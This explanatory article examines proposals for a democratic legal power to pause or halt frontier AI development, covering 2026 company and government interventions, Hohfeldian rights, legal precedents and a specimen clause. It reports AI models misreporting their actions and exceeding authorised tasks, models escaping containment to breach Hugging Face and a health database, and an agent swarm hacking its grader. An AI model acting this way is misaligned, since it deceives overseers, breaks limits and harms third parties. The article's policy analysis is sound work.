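# A democratic right to pause, slow down or halt AI development

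## Who decides today whether AI development continues

A democratic right to pause AI would be a legal power, held by the public or by a body acting for it, to slow, suspend or end work on the most capable AI systems. No country has enacted one. The idea appears in proposals, bills and opinion research, and in a political debate that became much more intense in the second half of 2026. The debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese developers. For now, these companies decide whether it continues, though governments can intervene at certain points, as the US government did in 2026.

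### From chips to release

To create a frontier model, developers first build or rent data centres with many thousands of specialised processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. They then train the model for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text well, and train it further to carry out tasks such as writing software or operating a computer. Staff usually test the model and use it to write code and run experiments for its successor before anyone outside the company sees it. Most developers release the model over the internet, to everyone or to chosen customers, and can switch it off again. Some publish the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training, for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

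Development could stop at any of these stages, but some are much easier for outsiders to see than others. Chips are physical goods, so a government can block their export, although this doesn't affect chips already installed. A company can stop a training run in an afternoon, but outsiders may not know the run exists. Internal use is even harder to observe. Release is public, and most existing legal powers apply at that stage.

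A slowdown limits how fast capabilities may grow while work continues. A pause, usually called a moratorium in legislation, stops the work until a set date or until some condition is met. A halt stops the work with no planned end.

### What companies can stop

A developer can stop its own work at any stage without permission. OpenAI did so repeatedly in 2026. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, reported that the company had paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks before offering it to a limited set of users, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff added new guardrails.

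On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* described the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision was about release, and keeping a model from customers does not by itself stop a company from using it internally or training the next one.

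Developers also make promises about future stops. The larger ones publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires extra safeguards when a model reaches specified thresholds of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Promises to stop altogether tend to be vaguer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't name any test result or outside judgement that would trigger a stop, so the company would have to notice that its own belief had changed when stopping would cost it a great deal.

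### What governments can stop

The clearest case of a government stopping a frontier model came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 widely that week, then took both models offline. An Associated Press report, published by Broadband Breakfast as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

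Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its AI models, citing a national security threat they did not describe, according to an Axios account relayed in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). In the same account, Anthropic had already completed testing with the government and had its approval to deploy Fable. These claims all come from one unnamed source who refers to Anthropic as "we", so they are best read as the company's side.

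The stop was short. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and by 30 June it had withdrawn the controls. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

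Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary written days after the order, called the order "entirely arbitrary". A report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the order. It was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed danger threshold, and it relied on export law, which Congress wrote for other purposes. The criticism is fair as far as the public record goes. Still, the episode showed that the US government can take a model away from its users within an afternoon. It showed much less about whether the government can stop development, since the controls governed who could use the two models and where, and did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones.

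The US government also relies on requests to AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which the government may review an advanced model for up to 30 days, focusing on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, and that by July the administration had published neither the procedures nor the definitions. OpenAI nonetheless delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model when the government asked, and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name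 only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to make it public. If that is right, the United States has something close to a licensing system for frontier models, with rules that citizens cannot read.

European law is more explicit. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held these enforcement powers since August 2026. A panel of scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. But the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the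 Commission's strongest power applies late in the process.

American states have chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. A similar law in Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028. A developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports incidents can continue training.

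None of these arrangements gives the public a direct say. Voters' only role is to choose some of the officials who hold the powers, or the people who appoint them.

### How the question became public

The first widely noticed call to stop came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Altman and Amodei did not. Some AI ethics researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that it focused on hypothetical future threats and neglected harms that AI was already causing. No laboratory paused in response. In October 2025 the same institute organised a shorter statement calling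 for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that would greatly outperform all humans at nearly all mental tasks) until the public supported going ahead, among other conditions.

In the summer of 2026, the debate turned to actual incidents. The Free Press Journal reports that, from July onwards, two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Another OpenAI model got into an Australian health system database. Amodei later attributed the Hugging Face breach to a swarm of AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small.

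Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September. In a post quoted in Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*, he wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. One departing employee's account is weak evidence of what his colleagues think, but Anthropic's chief executive published a fairly similar view within days.

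In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was the Hugging Face swarm. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

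Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, especially China. This plan is a slowdown in the terms set out above. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in the November sequel he called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the 2023 letter made little sense at the time, because people could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones that existed then. He argues that an extra year or two now could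 greatly reduce the danger.

His rivals quickly agreed. Altman wrote that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was right though the details needed work. Musk, who now runs a competing AI developer, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding capabilities back would be a much smaller concession than Amodei had asked for, since it would leave training and internal use unchanged.

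President Trump refused, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Over the next days he called the warnings a hoax and the campaign for a slowdown a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. In a post that NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes David Sacks, his former AI adviser, telling the companies to slow down by themselves if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks was right that companies need no legal permission to slow down, but Amodei's argument was that a single company slowing down alone would not be enough.

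Beijing had its own objections to Amodei's essay. He had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and wanted to keep American restrictions on advanced chip sales to China, while also asking China to cooperate on the pace of AI development. A foreign ministry spokesperson answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States keeps restricting China's access to computing power. The two governments have since taken at least one small step toward cooperation, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

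On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On the same day he ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so in official American usage the term now covers AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. The companies undertake to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. None of these steps limits the pace of development. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

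Two further proposals followed on 30 November, within hours of each other. Amodei's sequel asked for legislation. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models, with the power to block training as well as deployment. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them as safeguards improve. Before crossing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable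 models in September, which by its own account put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it argued that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot tell whether the others are slowing down too. Its proposal does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the agreement.

### The public's place in these plans

Both companies say the decision belongs partly to others. Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and listed time for public deliberation as one benefit of a slower pace. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly well-behaved AI could slip out of human control if it became too much smarter than people, so society should decide how much smarter it may become. Yet Amodei's three steps involve only evaluators, companies and governments, and OpenAI's limits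 would come from an agreement among laboratories. Neither plan includes a vote or any other procedure by which society would decide.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who writes from outside the industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He considers Amodei's sincerity less important than whether an industry should police itself at all. A stronger role for government would partly answer that objection, but it would do little for people who live under a different government. The Australians whose health system an OpenAI model entered, for example, do not elect the US Congress or president and have no vote on OpenAI's board.

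## What kind of legal right it would be

A legal right could give those people a say, but "right" can mean several things in law. A resident might be entitled to damages when a model breaks into a hospital's records, to a hearing before a company builds a data centre, or to a vote on whether a training run may go ahead, which is the only one of the three that could stop the run.

Lawyers still distinguish legal positions using the vocabulary of the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), who divided rights into four basic parts: the privilege, the claim, the power and the immunity. Most familiar rights combine several of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) uses the example of owning a computer. The owner may use it (a privilege), other people must leave it alone (a claim), the owner can lend it or give it away (a power), and nobody else can do so on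 the owner's behalf (an immunity).

### Claims, powers and immunities

A person or company has a privilege to do something if it has no duty to refrain from it. Frontier developers in the United States have a privilege to start larger training runs, since no statute forbids it. They also have a privilege to slow down, as David Sacks pointed out.

A person has a claim when someone else owes them a duty. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes her the duty to pay them. If a law made developers owe each resident a duty to keep a working off switch for every model, every resident would have a claim against them. Existing AI law often creates no such claim. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the reporting deadline in New York's RAISE Act, so a resident harmed by a late report has no claim under it.

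A power is the ability to change what somebody must or may do. In the encyclopedia's example, a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, and the midshipman, who had been free not to scrub, now has a duty to do it. A public power over AI would work the same way. If voters approved a pause, a developer that had been free to train its model would have a duty to stop. Before the vote, the developer would have what Hohfeld calls a liability, which means only that someone else can change its duties and has nothing to do with fault or damages.

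A person has an immunity when others lack the legal power to change that person's rights or duties. The US Congress cannot require citizens to kneel before a cross, so citizens have an immunity against such a law. If a constitution let voters pause AI development and barred the legislature from repealing that provision, voters would have both a power and an immunity. Without the immunity, legislators could abolish the power the first time voters used it.

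Most proposals for a pause describe a power, even when they are worded as prohibitions. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence asked for a ban until the public supported going ahead, which would put a duty on developers and give the public a power to help lift the ban. Amodei's plan for agencies that can block training also describes a power, though officials would hold it. OpenAI's limits would at first be promises between laboratories, which would give the laboratories claims on one another but give the public no rights.

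The practical reason for preferring powers to claims is that lawmakers must fix the content of a claim in advance, and nobody can yet say in which month or at which model development should stop. If a legislature could say, it could simply enact a duty to stop at that point, and the public would then be enforcing a decision that others had made.

### A say in AI, short of a veto

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Right to AI* that AI has become infrastructure, like a city's streets, and that the people who live with it are entitled to shape it. They call this a "power right", in contrast to a privilege, which would only let people use the technology. They also distinguish it from narrower entitlements, such as the right to an explanation of an automated decision. It would let communities help set the objectives of AI systems, the rules for data and the level of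 acceptable risk.

The paper adapts Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation into four tiers. At the bottom, people are consumers who may fill in a feedback form. In the second tier, companies take some public input on their own terms, and in the third, governments set the rules. At the top, citizens have considerable authority, with assemblies that oversee deployment and audits.

The recommendations are more modest than the top tier. Cities and civic groups would set up local AI councils "with advisory roles", which might later gain authority to make decisions. An advisory council has no power in Hohfeld's sense, since nothing it does changes what a developer may lawfully do. The paper proposes no veto, no pause and no event that would trigger a decision. Its nine case studies mostly concern how to build a system well, such as one in which donors, volunteers and recipient organisations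 designed an algorithm for distributing donations. The closest to a veto is a Māori initiative in which a community controls the sharing of its language data. Still, the top tier would create a veto if anyone built it, because a binding public limit on acceptable risk would stop any system that exceeded it.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale of how much power a democratic process has over a decision. At level 0, a company or government decides alone. At level 1, a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly, informs the decision. At level 2, the output of the process takes effect by default, but the authority can still amend or veto it through a procedure set in advance. At level 3, the output is binding. At level 4, a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition occurs, so the authority no longer chooses when to start it.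 At level 5, the public also controls the rules of the process. A meaningful right to pause would have to reach level 3, and probably level 4, because a government that alone decides when to hold a vote can avoid an unwelcome result by never holding one.

Their example of a high level is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. They rate its rulings on individual posts at level 4 and its broader policy advice at level 1, and note that Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The board's later history shows how a power can be weakened when its holder has no immunity. Stanger (2026) recounts in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. The board could still rule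 on posts, but the company had changed the rules for those posts.

### What existing collective rights allow

Several bodies of law already give groups rights over projects that affect them, but these laws differ in whether the group can refuse a project.

The Aarhus Convention is a European treaty that gives the public access to information, participation in decisions and access to justice on environmental matters. According to the European Commission, the EU and all 27 of its member states are parties. The European Environmental Bureau's *Case Law of ACCC 2004–2025* (2026) collects the findings of the committee that hears complaints under the treaty. In a Spanish case, the committee found that authorities must take due account of public comments, but that this duty does not give the public a right to veto a project or require that people who live nearby have the final say.

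The duty to listen is still demanding. Authorities must consider every comment seriously and explain why they rejected it, and they may not leave the replies to a developer's consultant. The public may argue for the "zero option" of not going ahead at all. Spain broke the treaty when it made people travel 30 or 200 kilometres to read thousands of pages on two computers within a month. Extending the life of a nuclear plant from 40 years to 60 also requires public participation. The committee asks whether a change could alter an activity's basic parameters, whatever the authority finally decides. A similar test might suit AI, where developers often improve a released model by training it further.

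An Aarhus right is a set of claims to be heard on a public decision, so it depends on a public authority having a decision to make. No authority in the United States or Europe currently decides whether a frontier training run may start. A similar treaty for AI would achieve little until developers needed a permit from some agency to start one.

The rights of indigenous peoples come closer to a veto. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, states should consult indigenous peoples to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their lands. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a project can go ahead if consent is refused. Many states treat the provision as a duty to seek consent in good faith, after which they may proceed. The declaration is stricter on some matters, such as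 relocation, which it prohibits without the people's consent. It is not a binding treaty, so the legal effect of a refusal depends mostly on national law.

Australia's Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act of 1976 gives traditional owners a real power to refuse consent to mineral exploration on their land. A refusal normally keeps the applicant away for five years, though the federal government can override it by proclaiming that the national interest requires the project. Owners who agree to exploration cannot later refuse the mine, so they have to decide before the company has spent large sums on the site. Lawmakers designing a veto over AI would also have to choose when it applies. It could apply before a data centre is built, when little is known about the models it will train, or before a model is released, when the developer has already spent the money.

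Courts enforce constitutional environmental rights. Montana's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment", and in *Held v. Montana* a group of young residents used it to challenge two state laws. One kept agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews. The other denied preventive remedies, such as court orders that stop a project in advance, to people who raised climate issues in lawsuits over those reviews. JURIST's *Montana Supreme Court affirms landmark climate ruling in favor of youth activists* (2024) reports that a trial court found both laws unconstitutional in 2023. The state did not defend the remedies law on appeal, according to University College Cork's *Held v Montana*. In December 2024 the Montana Supreme Court (2024) upheld the ruling and held that the right includes a stable climate system.

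The plaintiffs won the removal of a legal bar to studying emissions, under a statute meant to inform the public and the legislature, but the judgment did not close a mine or a power station. The stronger part of the right is its immunity from legislation. When legislators tried to narrow what the constitution protected, the court struck down their laws. A similar constitutional right to safe AI would let residents challenge a law that told regulators to ignore catastrophic risks, but would not give them a vote on whether a company may train its next model.

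Two UN treaties of 1966 contain the broadest rights. Under Article 1 of both the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, all peoples may freely determine their political status and pursue their development. Article 25 of the civil and political covenant gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives. Advocates of a pause can cite these articles, but neither gives anyone the means to stop a particular project. In *Marshall v. Canada* (1991), the UN Human Rights Committee found that even a group directly affected by a decision has no unconditional right to choose how it takes part, so parliamentary elections satisfy Article 25. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has ratified only the civil and political covenant, and China only the economic, social and cultural one.

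### What a text has to settle

None of these models could be copied for AI unchanged. A drafter would first have to choose who holds the right. It could be all voters in a referendum, a legislature, a citizens' assembly (residents chosen by lot to mirror the population) or an agency acting in the public's name. Who gets a vote matters as much as the type of body. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a vote among only those able to carry out a risky project would leave out everyone who had judged it a bad idea and so never developed the means to do it. A vote among frontier AI developers would have this bias. Including everyone affected would avoid it, but that may mean the population of the world, and no institution exists to count its votes.

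The right could cover the release of AI models, their training, or the chips and data centres they depend on. A power over release alone would not affect training or internal use. A power over training would reach further, but the law would have to define which training it covers. Most laws use a compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used to train a model, which California's SB 53 sets at 10²⁶. Local governments already decide whether a data centre can be built, but refusing permission does not affect centres that are already running.

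The text must also specify what triggers a decision, which could be a petition, a fixed date, a test result or an incident such as the Hugging Face breach. Automatic triggers are harder to evade, provided a body other than the developer that caused an incident reports it.

The most consequential choice may be whether development is lawful until the public, or a body acting for it, stops it (a public veto) or unlawful until the public or that body approves it (a prior consent rule). Prior consent rules apply to new drugs, which a company may not sell until a regulator approves them, and to new nuclear plants in some American states, which require a popular vote first. Stanger describes a small-scale version for AI, a community system called a Kami whose three-year charter lapses unless a local board votes to renew it.

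The default matters more as the required majority rises. Suppose changing the default takes 60 per cent of the vote, and 55 per cent of voters want to stop training. Under a public veto, training continues because the vote to stop it fails. Under a prior consent rule, training stays illegal because only 45 per cent want to allow it. In general, if a change needs a share *m* of the vote, the default stands whenever support for stopping is between 1 − *m* and *m*. That range is very narrow with a simple majority, but with a two-thirds requirement it runs from one third to two thirds, which would cover most close political questions.

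The default also determines who must gather the information. People cannot vote to stop a training run they have not heard of, so a public veto over training needs a separate rule requiring developers to announce their runs. Under a prior consent rule, developers must come forward and make their case. The work also stays stopped if the process fails or stalls, for example because a ballot is cancelled or litigation lasts a year. Some see this as the rule's main attraction, for moral reasons that are part of the case for requiring consent, while others see it as a way to ban AI through delay.

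Unless a pause expires on a set date, the legal text has to state a release condition, meaning something that must be true, and that somebody must confirm, before the pause ends. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the safety concerns. They lifted the moratorium after a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines, as Bostrom and colleagues recount. The scientists set the condition and judged for themselves that they had met it. Critics of the AI companies would hardly be satisfied if the companies did the same. But if nobody can confirm that a condition has been met, the pause becomes a halt.

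Finally, the text has to say who owes the duty and who can enforce it. If only the developer owes it, the data-centre company that rents out the chips could keep serving a customer it suspects of breaking the pause. If only the government can sue, a government that dislikes the pause can leave it unenforced. In *Held*, alleging a violation of the constitutional right was enough by itself to let the young plaintiffs sue, according to the ABA Journal's *Montana Supreme Court rules for youths claiming right to clean environment*. Without such a rule, a resident might have to prove a personal injury from a training run, which would be nearly impossible before the harm occurs.

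### When several bodies hold the power

Because AI crosses borders, some may want to give the power to several bodies, such as the legislatures of ten countries. If any one of them can stop development, a mistaken stop can become more likely. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of calling for a stop when development ought to continue. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

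The chance of a mistake is the same when any one of the ten can permit development and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly allowing something dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, *N* people all want what is best for everyone, and each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. No one in the model is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic person determines whether the project goes ahead.

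Frontier AI is in roughly this position today, since any one of several developers can take the next step whatever the others think. Commercial motives, which the model leaves out, presumably make the problem worse. Handing out vetoes would replace this problem with its opposite, because the most pessimistic veto holder would then decide. A prior consent rule requiring all ten legislatures to agree would have the same effect, because it gives each of them a veto.

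Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one remedy. The threshold could also fall between one body and a majority, and the best choice depends on how often the bodies miss a real danger. The table uses the same 5 per cent rate of false alarms and, for illustration, a 40 per cent chance that any given body misses a real danger.

| Bodies needed to stop, out of ten | Chance of a mistaken stop | Chance of missing a needed stop |
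| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 6 | under 0.001% | 37% |

With these numbers, a single veto produces far too many false stops, and a majority rule misses more than a third of the real dangers. Requiring three of the ten legislatures to agree does well on both counts. The exact figures are only a rough guide, because legislatures that read the same reports and fear the same rivals will tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always erred together, the chance of a mistaken stop would be 5 per cent under every rule. Some disagreements would also be about values, such as how much risk is worth a faster cure for cancer, and these aren't errors that a voting rule can average out.

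A mistaken stop and a mistaken permission may also do different amounts of harm. Voters can lift a pause the following year, while an AI system that has escaped human control may be impossible to recall. People who believe this will accept more mistaken stops than people who think that delay causes deaths or lets a rival state take the lead. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history gives some support to people who acted alone, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his peers would presumably have voted against it.

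Holding repeated votes raises the chance of a mistaken stop, just as adding more bodies does. If one electorate votes every year, with a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken stop each time, the chance of at least one mistaken stop in a decade is about 40 per cent.

### A specimen clause

The draft below shows how the choices fit together. It is an illustration only, and no legislature or campaign has proposed it.

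> (1) The voters of this state may suspend frontier training. Frontier training means any training that brings the total computation behind an AI model above 10²⁷ operations. A developer must notify the regulator 60 days before starting it. (2) The state must hold a vote within 90 days if 3 per cent of registered voters petition for one, or if the regulator reports that a model has escaped its developer's control. (3) If more than half of those voting approve, and they make up at least 30 per cent of registered voters, no developer may start or continue frontier training in this state for twelve months. (4) The suspension ends sooner if a citizens' assembly of 150 residents finds, by a two-thirds majority, that developers have met the safety conditions printed on the ballot. (5) Each developer owes the duty in clause 3 to every resident, and any resident may ask a court to enforce it. (6)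 The legislature may not repeal or narrow this section without the voters' approval.

This is a public veto held by a single electorate. It covers only training, so during a suspension developers could still sell their existing models and use them to write code for their next model. To turn the veto into a prior consent rule, only paragraph 3 would need to change. It would forbid frontier training unless voters had approved it within the past twelve months. The petition in paragraph 2 would then be unnecessary, because developers would request the ballot.

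The 30 per cent requirement gets stricter as turnout falls. If half of registered voters turn out, a suspension needs 60 per cent of the votes, and at 40 per cent turnout it needs 75 per cent. Opponents of a pause might therefore have a better chance of blocking it by staying at home than by voting against it.

Timing is a weak point because a training run can take just a few weeks, so a developer could finish one between the petition and the ballot. The law could suspend training from the day the petition succeeds, but then 3 per cent of voters could stop the work for three months whenever they liked, which is the same problem as the single veto in the ten-body example. A stop that begins only when the regulator reports an escaped model would be easier to defend, but it would depend on trusting the regulator to make that report.

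Paragraph 4 lets the assembly shorten a pause but not extend it. If 51 of the 150 members refuse to agree, the pause runs to its full term and then lapses unless a new vote renews it. The draft does not specify who writes the safety conditions for the ballot, and a hostile official could make them trivial.

Paragraph 1 creates a power, and paragraph 5 adds a claim so that residents would not have to rely on the attorney general. Paragraph 6 is meant as an immunity, but it would work as one only if it were in the state's constitution. In an ordinary statute it would give almost no protection, because a later legislature could repeal paragraph 6 first and then the rest. Even a constitutional clause would protect voters only against their own legislature, since a valid federal law overrides a state constitution.

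## The case for requiring public consent first

Under the specimen clause, developers may train until voters tell them to stop. The strictest position in the debate reverses that default and forbids anyone from building superintelligence until the public has agreed to it. People hold this view for two reasons, either of which could support it alone. Some think a democracy should decide whether to go through so large a change, even a safe one. Others think it is wrong to risk the lives of people who had no say in the decision.

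### The Statement and the Declaration

The best-known version is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". A system that scientists trusted but the public didn't want would therefore stay illegal. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

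The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". A statute would need its own definition, because a system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was poor at handling people might be illegal under the announcement's wording but legal under the Statement's.

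The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, released in March 2026, repeats both conditions but changes one word. It requires consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely", where the Statement had "will be". The new wording is easier to satisfy, because experts might agree that a careful developer could build superintelligence safely without believing that any existing company would.

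The Declaration also holds that major transitions, in which AI would transform people's jobs or their life as citizens, need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". This covers far more than superintelligence, since ordinary office software could transform much of people's work. The clause seems to exclude an executive order and allow an act of a legislature, but it doesn't specify whose support would be enough. Signatories endorse only the "spirit" of the principles, so the clause shouldn't be treated as a draft law.

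### A green light as well as guardrails

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former domestic policy adviser to President Biden, make a democratic case that doesn't rely on AI being dangerous. In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), they observe that most public debate is about guardrails, meaning rules for how companies build AI. They ask whether a democracy should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They argue that citizens of a democracy govern together as equals, and that AGI could change their economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. Building AGI is a choice, and a few people at a few companies are now making it. Even if those people mean well, a company board can't represent everyone whose life would change.

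Inviting public comments doesn't give a company the public's consent. The company still decides which questions are open to "democratic inputs", and Lazar and Pascal expect investors' financial influence to determine the rest. They allow that the public might consent, in which case they would want a publicly funded developer to work alongside the private ones.

They also doubt that an AGI that obeyed its operators would be safe for democracy. If it governed better than humans do, people would be strongly tempted to let it run agencies, then choose their priorities, and eventually decide most things, without anyone having seized power. Off switches would be little help, because people who supervise automated systems tend to fail at the critical moment.

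The argument seems to require public consent for too many technologies. The internet also changed economies and politics, and no electorate approved it in advance. Lazar and Pascal can answer that AGI would change far more, but then they need to say how much change calls for a vote. Their precedent, human cloning, helps somewhat because it shows that societies can decline a technology. But governments mostly did that through ordinary legislation, and cloning never had an industry of this size behind it. Lazar and Pascal also define AGI as matching the median human at any cognitive task, which is far short of superintelligence. Today's models already do so on many tasks, so a vote on these terms may be overdue.

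### The argument from imposed risk

The case from danger is easier to assess as a series of steps:

1. It is wrong to impose a grave risk on people unless they consent or a fair procedure authorises it.
2. Developers working towards superintelligence impose a grave risk on everyone.
3. People have not consented, and no fair procedure has authorised the work.
4. Therefore the work is wrong until people consent or a fair procedure authorises it.

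The first premise draws on a philosophical debate about whether exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if no harm follows. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* cites two of the debate's main works, Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990) and David McCarthy's "Rights, Explanation, and Risks" (1997). McCarthy argued that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them.

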